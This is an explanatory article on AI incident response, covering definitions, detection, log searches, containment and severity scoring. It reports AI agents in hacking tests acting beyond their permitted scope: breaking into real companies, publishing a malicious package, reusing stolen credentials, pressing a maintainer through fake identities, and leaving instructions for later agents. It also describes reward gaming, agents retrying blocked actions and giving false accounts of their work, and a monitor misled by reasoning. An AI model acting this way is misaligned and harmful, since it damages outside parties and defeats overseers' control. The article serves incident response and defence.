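# Incident response for AI systems: severity, reproduction and regression tests

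## How AI incidents differ from outages

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes or contributes to harm, or departs seriously from what its makers intended. Incident response means noticing the event, stopping it, finding out why it happened and trying to prevent it from happening again. Software companies have done this for decades, mostly for outages and break-ins. Much of what they learned applies to AI, but the rest assumes a kind of failure that AI systems often do not have.

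When a server goes down, requests fail, error counts climb and an automatic alert notifies an engineer. But an AI assistant can give harmful answers while its server is working normally. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a question-answering system that ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its answers had gone bad. A rebuild of its search index had changed how the system compared questions with documents, and 40% of the documents it fetched were now irrelevant. The model still wrote fluent answers from them. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59 while every health check passed.

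### The parts that can fail

The model is only one component of an AI system. When a customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant a question, the question first reaches the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and manages its memory. The harness places the question under a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the pharmacy wrote, such as "do not recommend doses, refer the customer to a pharmacist". It may also add memory, meaning notes from earlier conversations, and documents found through retrieval, a search over the company's own files. Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find passages close in meaning to the question.

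All of this goes to the model as one long text. The model is a set of weights, often billions of numbers set during training, which serving software runs on specialised chips called GPUs. At each step, the model outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A sampling step then picks one, partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. If the output contains a request for a tool, such as an order lookup or a refund, the harness runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. Filters check both the input and the output.

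Any of these parts can fail while the others work as designed. An edit to the system prompt can drop the line about doses. Memory can carry a false statement from one conversation into the next. Filters can let harmful text through or block valid requests. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) documents both filter failures in incident tickets at Microsoft. It also reports that faulty GPUs can turn a model's output into gibberish even when nothing is wrong with the weights, the prompt or the code.

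### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus on the definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The main proposed definitions differ on whether even quite ordinary events count.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities and the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes a company's financial loss. An event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms is a hazard. Hazards include near misses, where luck or a safeguard prevented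 the harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions for its common reporting form.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, counts some near misses as full incidents. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) bases this classification on what prevented the harm. It is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

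Security frameworks define incidents differently. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61, the standard American guide to incident response, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses a definition from a 2014 US law, which covers events that actually or imminently endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, as well as violations of law or of security and use policies. A chatbot can tell a customer to take a dangerous dose without meeting this definition.

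| Event | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Atherton and McGregor (AI Incident Database) | Nelson and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's medical advice injures a patient | Incident | Incident | Not an incident, unless there was an attack or a breach of law or policy |
| A worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot just in time | Hazard | Incident | As above |
| The robot's own safety system stops it | Hazard | Usually neither incident nor near harm | As above |
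| A chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody relies on it | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually an issue or a product error | As above |
| A chatbot service is down for an afternoon | Incident only if one of the four harms follows | Out of scope unless serious harm follows | Incident if someone caused it without authority |

NIST staff are aware of the gap. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* to split the field into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction, with separate guidance for each. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which real cases would justify new guidance in the existing publication. The proposed categories will overlap. McGregor points out, in slides on the AI Incident Database, that misuse of a hosted model is a security incident if the model is supposed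 to refuse the request.

The broad definition is more useful for responders. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, does not require harm. Under its definition, an incident occurs when a system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk that the organisation or society will tolerate. A team that opens a file only after someone has been harmed loses the chance to learn from its near misses. The narrower definitions matter later, when the team decides what to report and to whom.

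### The response cycle, and what AI adds to it

The 2012 edition of NIST's guide described a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues replaced the loop with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, and lessons from all of this work go into an improvement category within Identify. They made the change because the loop suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they want teams to share lessons as they find them, not just at the end. The basic steps are still preparing, detecting, containing, recovering and learning.

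The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) describes what AI adds to each of these phases. To prepare, a team also needs an inventory of its models and their owners, a version history for prompts as well as code, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls, and a prior decision about who may take a model offline. For detection, the framework adds signals that a server monitor does not collect: drift in inputs or outputs, unusual text volumes, conversations that classifiers flag as suspicious, and user complaints.

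Containment, which means stopping further harm before the cause is known, depends on how the system is built. For a plain chatbot, the Coalition suggests stricter input checks, content filtering and a lower temperature. An assistant with memory may need its memory reset, a retrieval system may need its data sources quarantined, and an agent (a system that acts through tools) may need its tools removed. Responders should first take forensic copies, including the weights and the retrieval database, since a memory reset can also wipe the evidence. Recovery means returning to a trusted version or retraining, attempting to reproduce the attack, and restoring service in stages. The review should follow within one or two weeks. Its lessons should also inform later training and adversarial tests, which ordinary postmortems (written accounts of what happened and what will change) seldom inform.

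The framework is a security document. Its incident types include drift, bias and harmful outputs, and one of its examples is an agent that closes the curtains when its user says "thanks", but all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks. A team whose assistant has begun to give bad advice without being attacked can use the framework's phases but will find little help in its playbooks.

### Where the usual routine breaks down

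Most of the trouble with AI incidents starts because no alarm goes off. Ordinary monitors track speed, error rates and uptime, which a wrong answer doesn't affect. In one company that Paul and Nandy studied, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, but the component that encoded users' questions kept the old one, so the two sets of embeddings no longer matched. Average similarity between questions and fetched documents dropped from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search still returned the usual number of documents. The model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

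Chen and colleagues found that people, either engineers or customers, reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in its other cloud services. Immaturity probably explains some of the gap, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The AI services' monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

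AI incidents can also be hard to reproduce. Because sampling is partly random, the same question can get a good answer one time and a dangerous one the next. In a post on AI incident response, Microsoft's security team describes how this affects the traditional method, in which responders replay the input to reproduce the bad output, patch the defect, and replay the input again to confirm the fix. If a behaviour appears in 2% of runs and nobody has fixed it, a single replay will still come out clean 98 times in 100, and fifty replays in a row will all come out clean more than a third of the time. A faulty GPU can cause the same pattern without any sampling, because it corrupts only the requests it handles, and a repeated request on a large service will probably go to a healthy GPU.

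An AI incident also tends to have causes in several layers, each with a different owner. Chen and colleagues describe a failed fine-tuning job, in which a customer trains a model further on their own data. The customer's file was malformed, the upload service did not check its format, and the job failed later in the back-end services. The original mistake, the missing check and the visible failure therefore belonged to three different parties. Split ownership slows the response even within one company, where 14.3% of the incidents that people reported had to move from one team to another, somewhat more than the 9.3% of automatic alerts that did not reach the right team at the first attempt.

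Incidents are harder to handle when they involve more than one company. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the provider responsible for the model's robustness and its standard guardrails, and the customer responsible for prompts, application-level filtering and incident detection. This division is reasonable, but it means the customer has to detect failures in a model whose weights it often cannot inspect, and the provider, which can change the weights, may never see those failures.

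Sometimes neither the provider nor the user notices the failure. Atherton and McGregor's example of a model title for an incident record describes an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. To the AI provider, the drafting presumably looked like any other successful session. The harm arose later, in a court's files, which the provider could not monitor. Unlike an outage, which affects the people using the service at that moment, a bad answer can end up in a document and affect people who have never used the service.

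Even after a team finds the cause of an AI failure, there may be no line of code to patch. Microsoft's team describes the root cause as a probability distribution shaped by training data, context and user input, and accepts that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect. In one case described by Chen and colleagues, instructions could be hidden in characters that do not appear on screen but still reach the model. Engineers added a step that strips those characters from users' requests, which closed that route but did not change the model.

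Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents in their study, but engineers ended only 7.6% of them by changing code. More often, they improvised a fix (22.4%), the service recovered by itself (19.7%) or they rolled back to an earlier version (15.2%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to deadline pressure, and improvised fixes made up 54.7% of the total in Microsoft's other cloud services, so these figures don't prove that AI failures resist patching. Repair times are better evidence. AI incidents took 1.12 units of time on average against 0.65 for the others, or about 70% longer, and they took longer under every type of fix. Microsoft's policy kept the real units out of the paper. Brennen (2026) argues in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that because finding the cause can take weeks, every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before it goes live, setting out what to do with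 the system in the meantime.

The last difference is that an investigator can ask an AI system, unlike a crashed server, what it did, and the reply may be false. The system generates that reply word by word, like the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the logs. A legal drafting tool that fabricates a precedent, which Atherton and McGregor list as a typical failure, has in effect given a false account of where its argument came from. Agents can also give false accounts of their actions. Suppose that a refund tool times out and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. If a responder questions the agent in the same conversation, it may well repeat the claim, because its earlier message is now part of its input. Responders need the tool's log to settle the matter, so the Coalition for Secure AI asks operators to preserve raw outputs and a trail of every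 external function the system ran. It also warns that attackers can target AI tools that analyse these trails.

### What the incident records show

Paul and Nandy's study of 150 incidents in systems with several AI components is the broadest attempt so far to sort these failures by mechanism. They took 97 incidents from public postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports of 2024 and 2025. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented root cause, and have either affected users or paged an engineer. Two researchers coded every case separately and merged their codes into 23 failure modes. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but they reached it after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it does not show how closely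 two people would agree without that reconciliation.

The failures spread fairly evenly over the system:

| Where the failure began | Share of the 150 incidents | Most frequent mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 25.3% | Outdated or mismatched search index |
| Generation | 20.7% | Invented content after poor retrieval |
| Tools | 19.3% | One slow tool holding up everything behind it |
| Orchestration (coordinating the steps) | 18.7% | Endless retries |
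| Integration (passing data between components) | 16.0% | Data changing type on the way |

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, about 500 times as long as crashes, which took 12 minutes. One retry loop ran up $2,400 in charges over a weekend because a tool kept returning a malformed reply and the system had no rule for when to stop retrying.

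Paul and Nandy also built a six-component test system, injected one fault for each failure mode, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without various defences. Quality checks between components caught 73% of the silent failures. Systems with three or more defences recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, against 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring. Paul and Nandy concede that unstructured monitoring alone is a naive baseline, since most production teams already have at least standard retries. The faults came from their own list, so the 73% is weak evidence of how well the checks would catch failures that nobody has catalogued.

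The sample's open-source cases lean towards two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and its company cases come from a small number of organisations. The entry rules also exclude single-model failures, failures that nobody managed to explain, and failures that nobody noticed. Because failures still running unnoticed are left out, silent failures are probably more common than 51%, and the average of 4.2 days is probably too short.

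Microsoft's records look quite different. Chen and colleagues drew general statistics from hundreds of thousands of AI-related incidents between June 2020 and February 2024, and closely read a much smaller set of severe ones. Of the severe incidents, 49.8% showed up as slow or degraded service, 35.7% as failed deployments, and only 14.5% as invalid output, meaning poor answers or malfunctioning filters. On these numbers, most serious incidents in an AI cloud service are still familiar kinds of outage, and a team that dropped its conventional monitoring to concentrate on model behaviour would be making a mistake. But Microsoft is one company selling infrastructure, and the data end before agents came into wide use. Its ticket system also mostly collects what monitors and paying customers report, so it would miss cases where a customer's user got bad advice and believed it.

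The third count is of incidents that involved an attacker. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, analysed 169 AI incidents reported in the media from 1988 to 2021. Brennen reports that 95% of them involved no attacker, which leaves eight or nine that did. Press coverage is a poor sample for this purpose, because journalists report discrimination and accidents with visible victims, while a company whose model has been stolen or poisoned has good reason to keep quiet and may not even know. The period also ends before chatbots reached the general public and before there were agents worth hijacking. Attacks could make up well over 5% of incidents today, but even if the share were several times higher, a response plan that begins by looking for an intruder would start most investigations in the wrong place.

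## Noticing an incident, measuring its reach and stopping it

A response can start only when somebody notices a problem, and with AI systems that can take months. Two cases from 2026 have unusually precise dates. In both, AI models took harmful actions on the real internet during tests of their hacking skills, and the testers found out afterwards.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures how well each new model can hack before releasing it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of these exercises ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

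On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts, the full records of past runs, only after this disclosure, on July 23. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that same day, as soon as it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and by July 24 it had found three incidents.

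Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which models reached real systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

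The search covered 141,006 runs, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In it, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In a follow-up report of September 9, Anthropic put the active work in each run at roughly 10 to 34 hours. All the runs had therefore ended long before anyone looked, so halting the tests in July could only prevent new incidents.

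### The UK institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so that its agents would work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the 122 runs, between July 25 and July 28. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a human maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

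Seventeen of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5, which went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code proposal. Detection had taken up to three days, but AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Reviewing all 122 runs, with automated scanning and experts reading transcripts, took hours and days more.

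### How incidents come to light

The most obvious way to learn of an incident is from a user's complaint. Complaints catch failures that nobody thought to monitor for, such as the mismatched search index in Paul and Nandy's study, which ran for nine days until a user complained. But a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain, and Anthropic's tests had no users to complain.

The victims of an AI agent's actions cannot be relied on to notice an incident either. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a smaller case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been asked to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as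 spam and never forwarded it, which prevented the harm but also left the police unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. A victim who does notice something may still not know what has happened. The maintainer who turned down the malicious code could see that the stranger was suspicious, but could not tell that a government test was behind the account.

Network alarms don't rely on anything the model writes, but they only detect traffic that looks unusual. AISI's alarm went off because of Tor, and by then the agents had been acting out of scope for up to three days. Creating an account or sending a message over an ordinary web connection looks much like normal browsing, especially on a system where browsing is allowed. Network alarms also can't detect bad advice, because it is sent as a normal reply.

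A live monitor reads the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls as they happen, so it is the only channel that can stop an action before it takes effect. AISI had not built one for its exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company has since deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Any such monitor is limited because someone has to specify in advance what it should look for.

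Other organisations are an underrated source of information about incidents. OpenAI learned from Irregular on July 29 that its models had attacked a real website, and it learned of the AISI case on August 3, six days after AISI's alarm (OpenAI, 2026). A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. A team that reads about an incident at a company with a similar system should search its own logs for the same thing that week. Such searches can find incidents that every other channel missed, though usually after the harm has happened.

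### Deciding that scattered complaints are one incident

Complaints tend to arrive one at a time, through different people and in different words, so someone has to judge whether they belong together. Suppose the pharmacy assistant normally gets two complaints a week about doses, and one week it gets seven. If complaints arrive independently, chance alone produces seven or more in about one week out of 220, so a team that tracks 50 kinds of complaint at that rate should expect a chance cluster this large about once a month.

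The features that complaints share are better evidence than the number of complaints. Suppose the pharmacy is testing a new system prompt on 10% of its customers, and six of the seven complaints come from that group. If the prompt had no effect on complaints, six or more of the seven would come from that group about six times in a million. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the model version, retrieved documents, tool calls and a session identifier with every exchange. With those fields and the prompt version, which matters just as much, a responder can sort complaints by shared component in minutes rather than relying on customers' descriptions alone.

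A workable rule is to treat complaints as one incident if a single change would probably stop them all. Anthropic counted four runs against the same company as one incident. AISI catalogued 19 actions but treated them as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained effort by one agent. When in doubt, merging is better, because a responder can split the incident later if a second cause turns up, whereas separate tickets may each look too minor for anyone to act on.

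The number of complaints is a poor measure of an incident's reach. If one affected customer in a hundred complains, seven complaints mean about 700 bad answers. The team has to search the logs to find the others.

### Searching the logs

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Having a model read them all would have been expensive, so Anthropic screened them in two stages. A cheap scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

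The wording does not rule out less serious incidents. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic rated their impact as minimal.

Two-stage screening works because false alarms are acceptable in the cheap first scan. The review can filter out any harmless transcripts the scan passes on, but it never sees the real cases the scan misses. The review itself must produce very few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only one transcript in a thousand, people would have to read 9,200 false alarms to find a handful of real cases.

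The number that matters most is recall, the share of real incidents that a search finds. In a two-stage search it is a product:

recall = (share of incidents in the logs searched) × (share the scan passes on) × (share the review recognises)

If the three factors have rates of 95%, 90% and 90%, the search finds 77% of the incidents. Teams tend to work on the scan and the review and assume the logs are complete. Anthropic's July search failed because the incriminating transcripts were not in the set it searched. METR had the same problem when it investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Its set of transcripts was incomplete, and its staff had to go back in mid-August for a fuller one (METR, 2026). A simple check is to compare the number of transcripts with a count from another source, such as billing records or the scheduler that started the runs.

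Finding all four known incidents again is only weak evidence of high recall, because a search that caught just 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, and an unknown incident may look quite different. Planting realistic test cases in the logs gives a firmer estimate. If a team plants 59 and the search finds every one, the team can be 95% confident that recall on cases of that kind is above 95%.

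In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues propose a standard pipeline for this work. NIST, which contributed to it, describes the central part as a loop of building, checking and improving a scanner. AISI's open-source tool Inspect Scout offers keyword scanners and scanners that use a language model, and its documentation explains how to measure their accuracy against human-labelled transcripts.

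A model that reviews transcripts has its own blind spots, so its results need checking. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning in the transcript kept describing the environment as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the research model's case, by contrast, the monitor raised a flag largely because the model had remarked on the harm in its reasoning, and the tool calls alone did not trigger it. It makes sense to run the review both with and without the reasoning, and to read whatever either version flags.

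A team can check the 472 million transcripts that the initial scan did not pass on by reading a random sample of them. If the true share of incidents is *p*, the chance that *n* random transcripts are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 random transcripts contain no incident, the team can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

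An upper bound of 0.1% would still allow about 470,000 incidents in 472 million transcripts. To show by random sampling that there are fewer than 100, the team would have to read about 14 million transcripts, more than Claude reviewed in the second stage of Anthropic's search. The bound also assumes that readers recognise every incident they read. If they miss a fifth of them, the bound rises to 0.125%.

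Random samples are still worth reading, because they catch gross errors in the scan. If the scan could not read a format used by 1% of the logs, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 such logs, and a reader would soon notice. Sampling also works for common failures, but it is a bad way to watch for rare ones. The four Anthropic incidents involved seven runs in all, and a reviewer who read a random 1% of runs would have had about a 7% chance of seeing at least one of those seven. Bad runs were much more common in AISI's exercise, at 8%, but someone who read ten of the 122 runs at random would still have had about a 41% chance of missing every bad one. With so few runs, it makes more sense to read them all.

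### Choosing how to contain it

Containment can begin before the search is complete. The usual measures differ in how much of the problem they stop and how much useful work they interrupt.

| Measure | What it stops | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the model or prompt | Behaviour that arrived with the new version | Loses the new version's other fixes | Memory, stored data, outside effects |
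| Switch off a tool | Actions through that tool | Tasks that need it fail | Bad advice, and actions through other tools |
| Revoke credentials | Access with those keys, including stolen copies | Breaks other services that share them | Accounts that the agent opened itself |
| Restrict a feature | Failures on one topic or for one group of users | Legitimate users lose it too | The same fault elsewhere in the product |
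| Add a temporary filter | Patterns that the team already knows | Blocks some valid requests | Variants that the filter does not match |
| Halt all runs | Everything still in progress | All useful work | Whatever the system has already sent or published |

Deciding whether to stop a test is fairly easy. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests a day before it had confirmed any incident, and this mostly caused delay. The disruption grew when Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August. AISI's response also went beyond its 122 runs, as it cut its own staff's access to the most capable models.

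A product that people rely on is harder to shut down. If the pharmacy assistant has started to give wrong doses, taking it offline at night also means parents can't ask it which pharmacy is open. The better first step is to restrict one feature, by sending every question about doses to a pharmacist and leaving the rest running. This works only if the team is fairly sure which answers the fault affects. If wrong answers are turning up on unrelated topics, the whole assistant should go offline.

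Filters are quick to add, but how much legitimate work they block depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its released models would have blocked the first three incidents. It doesn't use them in hacking tests because they flag so much of what the tests require.

Blocking one of an agent's actions can make matters worse if the agent keeps running. Anthropic warns that agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it, which makes out-of-scope actions more likely. It tested a classifier from its coding product that refuses single actions but lets the agent continue. The classifier would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a limited number of trials, the model often responded to a refusal by trying something similar with only simple changes, which the classifier usually blocked again. Switching off a tool mid-run carries the same risk,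 so responders should end the run as well. Agents also need a working way to abort. The early Opus 4.6 model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to do so.

### Why a rollback may not be enough

Teams often think first of rolling back, which is fast and familiar from other software. OpenAI did this in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. But a rollback can destroy the evidence needed to explain what went wrong. It can replace the prompt and settings that produced the failure, and restarting the service may clear caches and sessions that nobody has copied. Saving the current versions, settings and affected transcripts first usually takes minutes. If harm is continuing and that delay may be too long, the team can cut the system's outside connections and leave the machine intact. AISI isolated its machines, which stops an agent without necessarily wiping its disk.

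A rollback also changes only the component that the team rolls back. If an assistant has saved a false statement in its memory, the older model will read the same memory and may repeat it. A rollback can even make a retrieval system worse. If a team rolls back the component that encodes questions but not the search index, it will create the mismatch that caused Paul and Nandy's nine-day failure.

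In training, too, going back to an earlier version is only part of the fix. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, after the model had begun to game its rewards. It also changed the training environments, since the model could have learned the same habits from them again.

Effects outside the system are the hardest to reverse. By the time PyPI removed the malicious package, the 15 systems had already run it, and no change to Claude could undo the credential leak. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages on the code-hosting platform GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Replacing Mythos 5 with an older version would not have prevented that. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents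 had left behind. Responders therefore need a list of everything the system created, sent or changed externally, which they can compile only from the tool logs.

### Who may take a model offline

These measures are all slow if the person on duty has to ask for permission. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of roles makes the incident commander, who runs the response, accountable for taking a model offline. An AI engineer does the work, the legal team advises, and the communications team is informed. This division of labour is fine, but waiting for legal advice in the middle of the night could easily take up the whole hour in which AISI contained its incident. It is safer to let whoever is on call take any step that the team can reverse the next day, such as disabling a tool or restricting a feature, and to name a deputy who can halt the whole service when the commander is asleep.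 Turning the system back on should be harder than turning it off, and the Coalition wants leadership approval at key stages of recovery.

The authority to stop a system also has to extend across companies. The pharmacy can switch off its assistant, but it cannot roll back a model that belongs to its provider, so it needs a fallback that works without the model, even if that is only a page with a phone number. Anthropic had the reverse problem, since its models were running in somebody else's environment. It now asks every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to continuously monitor whether each run stays within the scope of the exercise. If a run leaves that scope, the monitor should alert a person and the exercise should end, so a false alarm would mean the partner loses one test run.

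## Rating severity

A severity level is a rank that a team gives an incident to decide whom to call, how fast to act and who else has to know. Agreeing on the levels in advance saves the team from arguing about these decisions during an incident. If the pharmacy has already agreed that a possibly fatal dose is a level 4, the engineer who reads the complaint at two in the morning can wake the incident commander without wondering whether the incident justifies it.

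The severity level should describe only how bad the incident is. Urgency is separate, because it measures how much worse things get with each hour of delay. An agent that has wiped a customer's only copy of a database has done severe damage, but once the run is over and no other data is at risk, another hour makes little difference. Confidence in the cause is also separate, since a patient's injury is equally severe whether or not anyone knows if the prompt, the search index or the model caused it. A team that combines severity, urgency and confidence into one number will give lower priority to grave incidents with unclear causes, even though those need the most investigators.

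The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Its publisher stresses that the score measures severity, not risk, but *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier criticism that companies often use it to rank risks.

### What an AI scale has to measure

Most published AI severity scales grade types of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the cases in the AI Incident Database, has 13 categories with five levels each, from negligible to catastrophic. Ten are based on a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe) and the sexual exploitation of children. Such additions matter because, as Microsoft warns, responders who find no fitting category will file a case under "other", and the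 team loses information about the type of harm.

Some schemes also separate actual from possible harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts 214 incidents with CSET labels that make this distinction. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) uses three grades: hazard, incident and serious incident.

| Dimension | What the responder asks |
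|---|---|
| Harm done | What has happened to people, property or rights so far? |
| Harm possible | What is the worst credible result if the next case goes badly? |
| People affected | How many people has it reached, including those who never used the system? |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the harm, and how long would that take? |
| Vulnerability | Are these people children, ill, or unable to check the answer? |
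| Acted or only spoke | Did the system change something itself, or did a person have to act on its words? |
| Failure rate | In what share of comparable cases does it happen? |
| Still happening | Is the system still doing it, and are people still relying on what it did earlier? |

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) divides reversibility into four tests, applied in turn: whether responders can contain the incident, regain control of the system, restore the data and software, and return society to its former state. An incident can pass the first test and fail a later one, as the credential leak through PyPI did.

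Gomez and colleagues also point out that existing severity scales don't account for who the victim is, although developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness. For example, a chatbot that agrees with everything is dangerous to someone with psychosis, even though most people would find it only a nuisance.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a rubric that raters can use to account for the difference between acting and speaking. An agent scores 0 for autonomy if a person approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks, and 1 if it acts alone on live or critical systems. For its tools, it scores 0 if they are read-only, 0.5 if they have narrowly limited write access, and 1 if they have broad authority over databases or cloud accounts.

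The failure rate is easy to misread because it depends on the denominator. An error that affects 0.05% of all answers may affect 5% of the answers on one subject.

### Ways of combining the dimensions

A weighted sum looks like the most scientific method. OWASP's scoring system for security flaws in agents, AIVSS, is a recent example. It starts from the CVSS score of the flaw and adds an uplift for ten properties of the agent, including autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1:

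uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session and uses them. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7, the factors add up to 8, and the threat multiplier is 0.97 because a working method of attack exists. The uplift is therefore 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.0, and the total is 9.7, which falls in the critical band (9.0 and above). Strong safeguards would multiply the total by 0.67, lowering it to 6.5, in the medium band.

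OWASP warns AIVSS users never to average scores from different findings, because the scale is ordinal and an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. This is good advice, but the AIVSS formula itself averages ordinal ratings by adding ten factors and dividing by ten. An agent with full autonomy, full tool access and zeros elsewhere gets only a fifth of the possible increase in score, although those two properties are all it needs to delete a database. AIVSS also requires a CVSS score as a starting point, but a chatbot's bad medical advice usually involves no software flaw to score.

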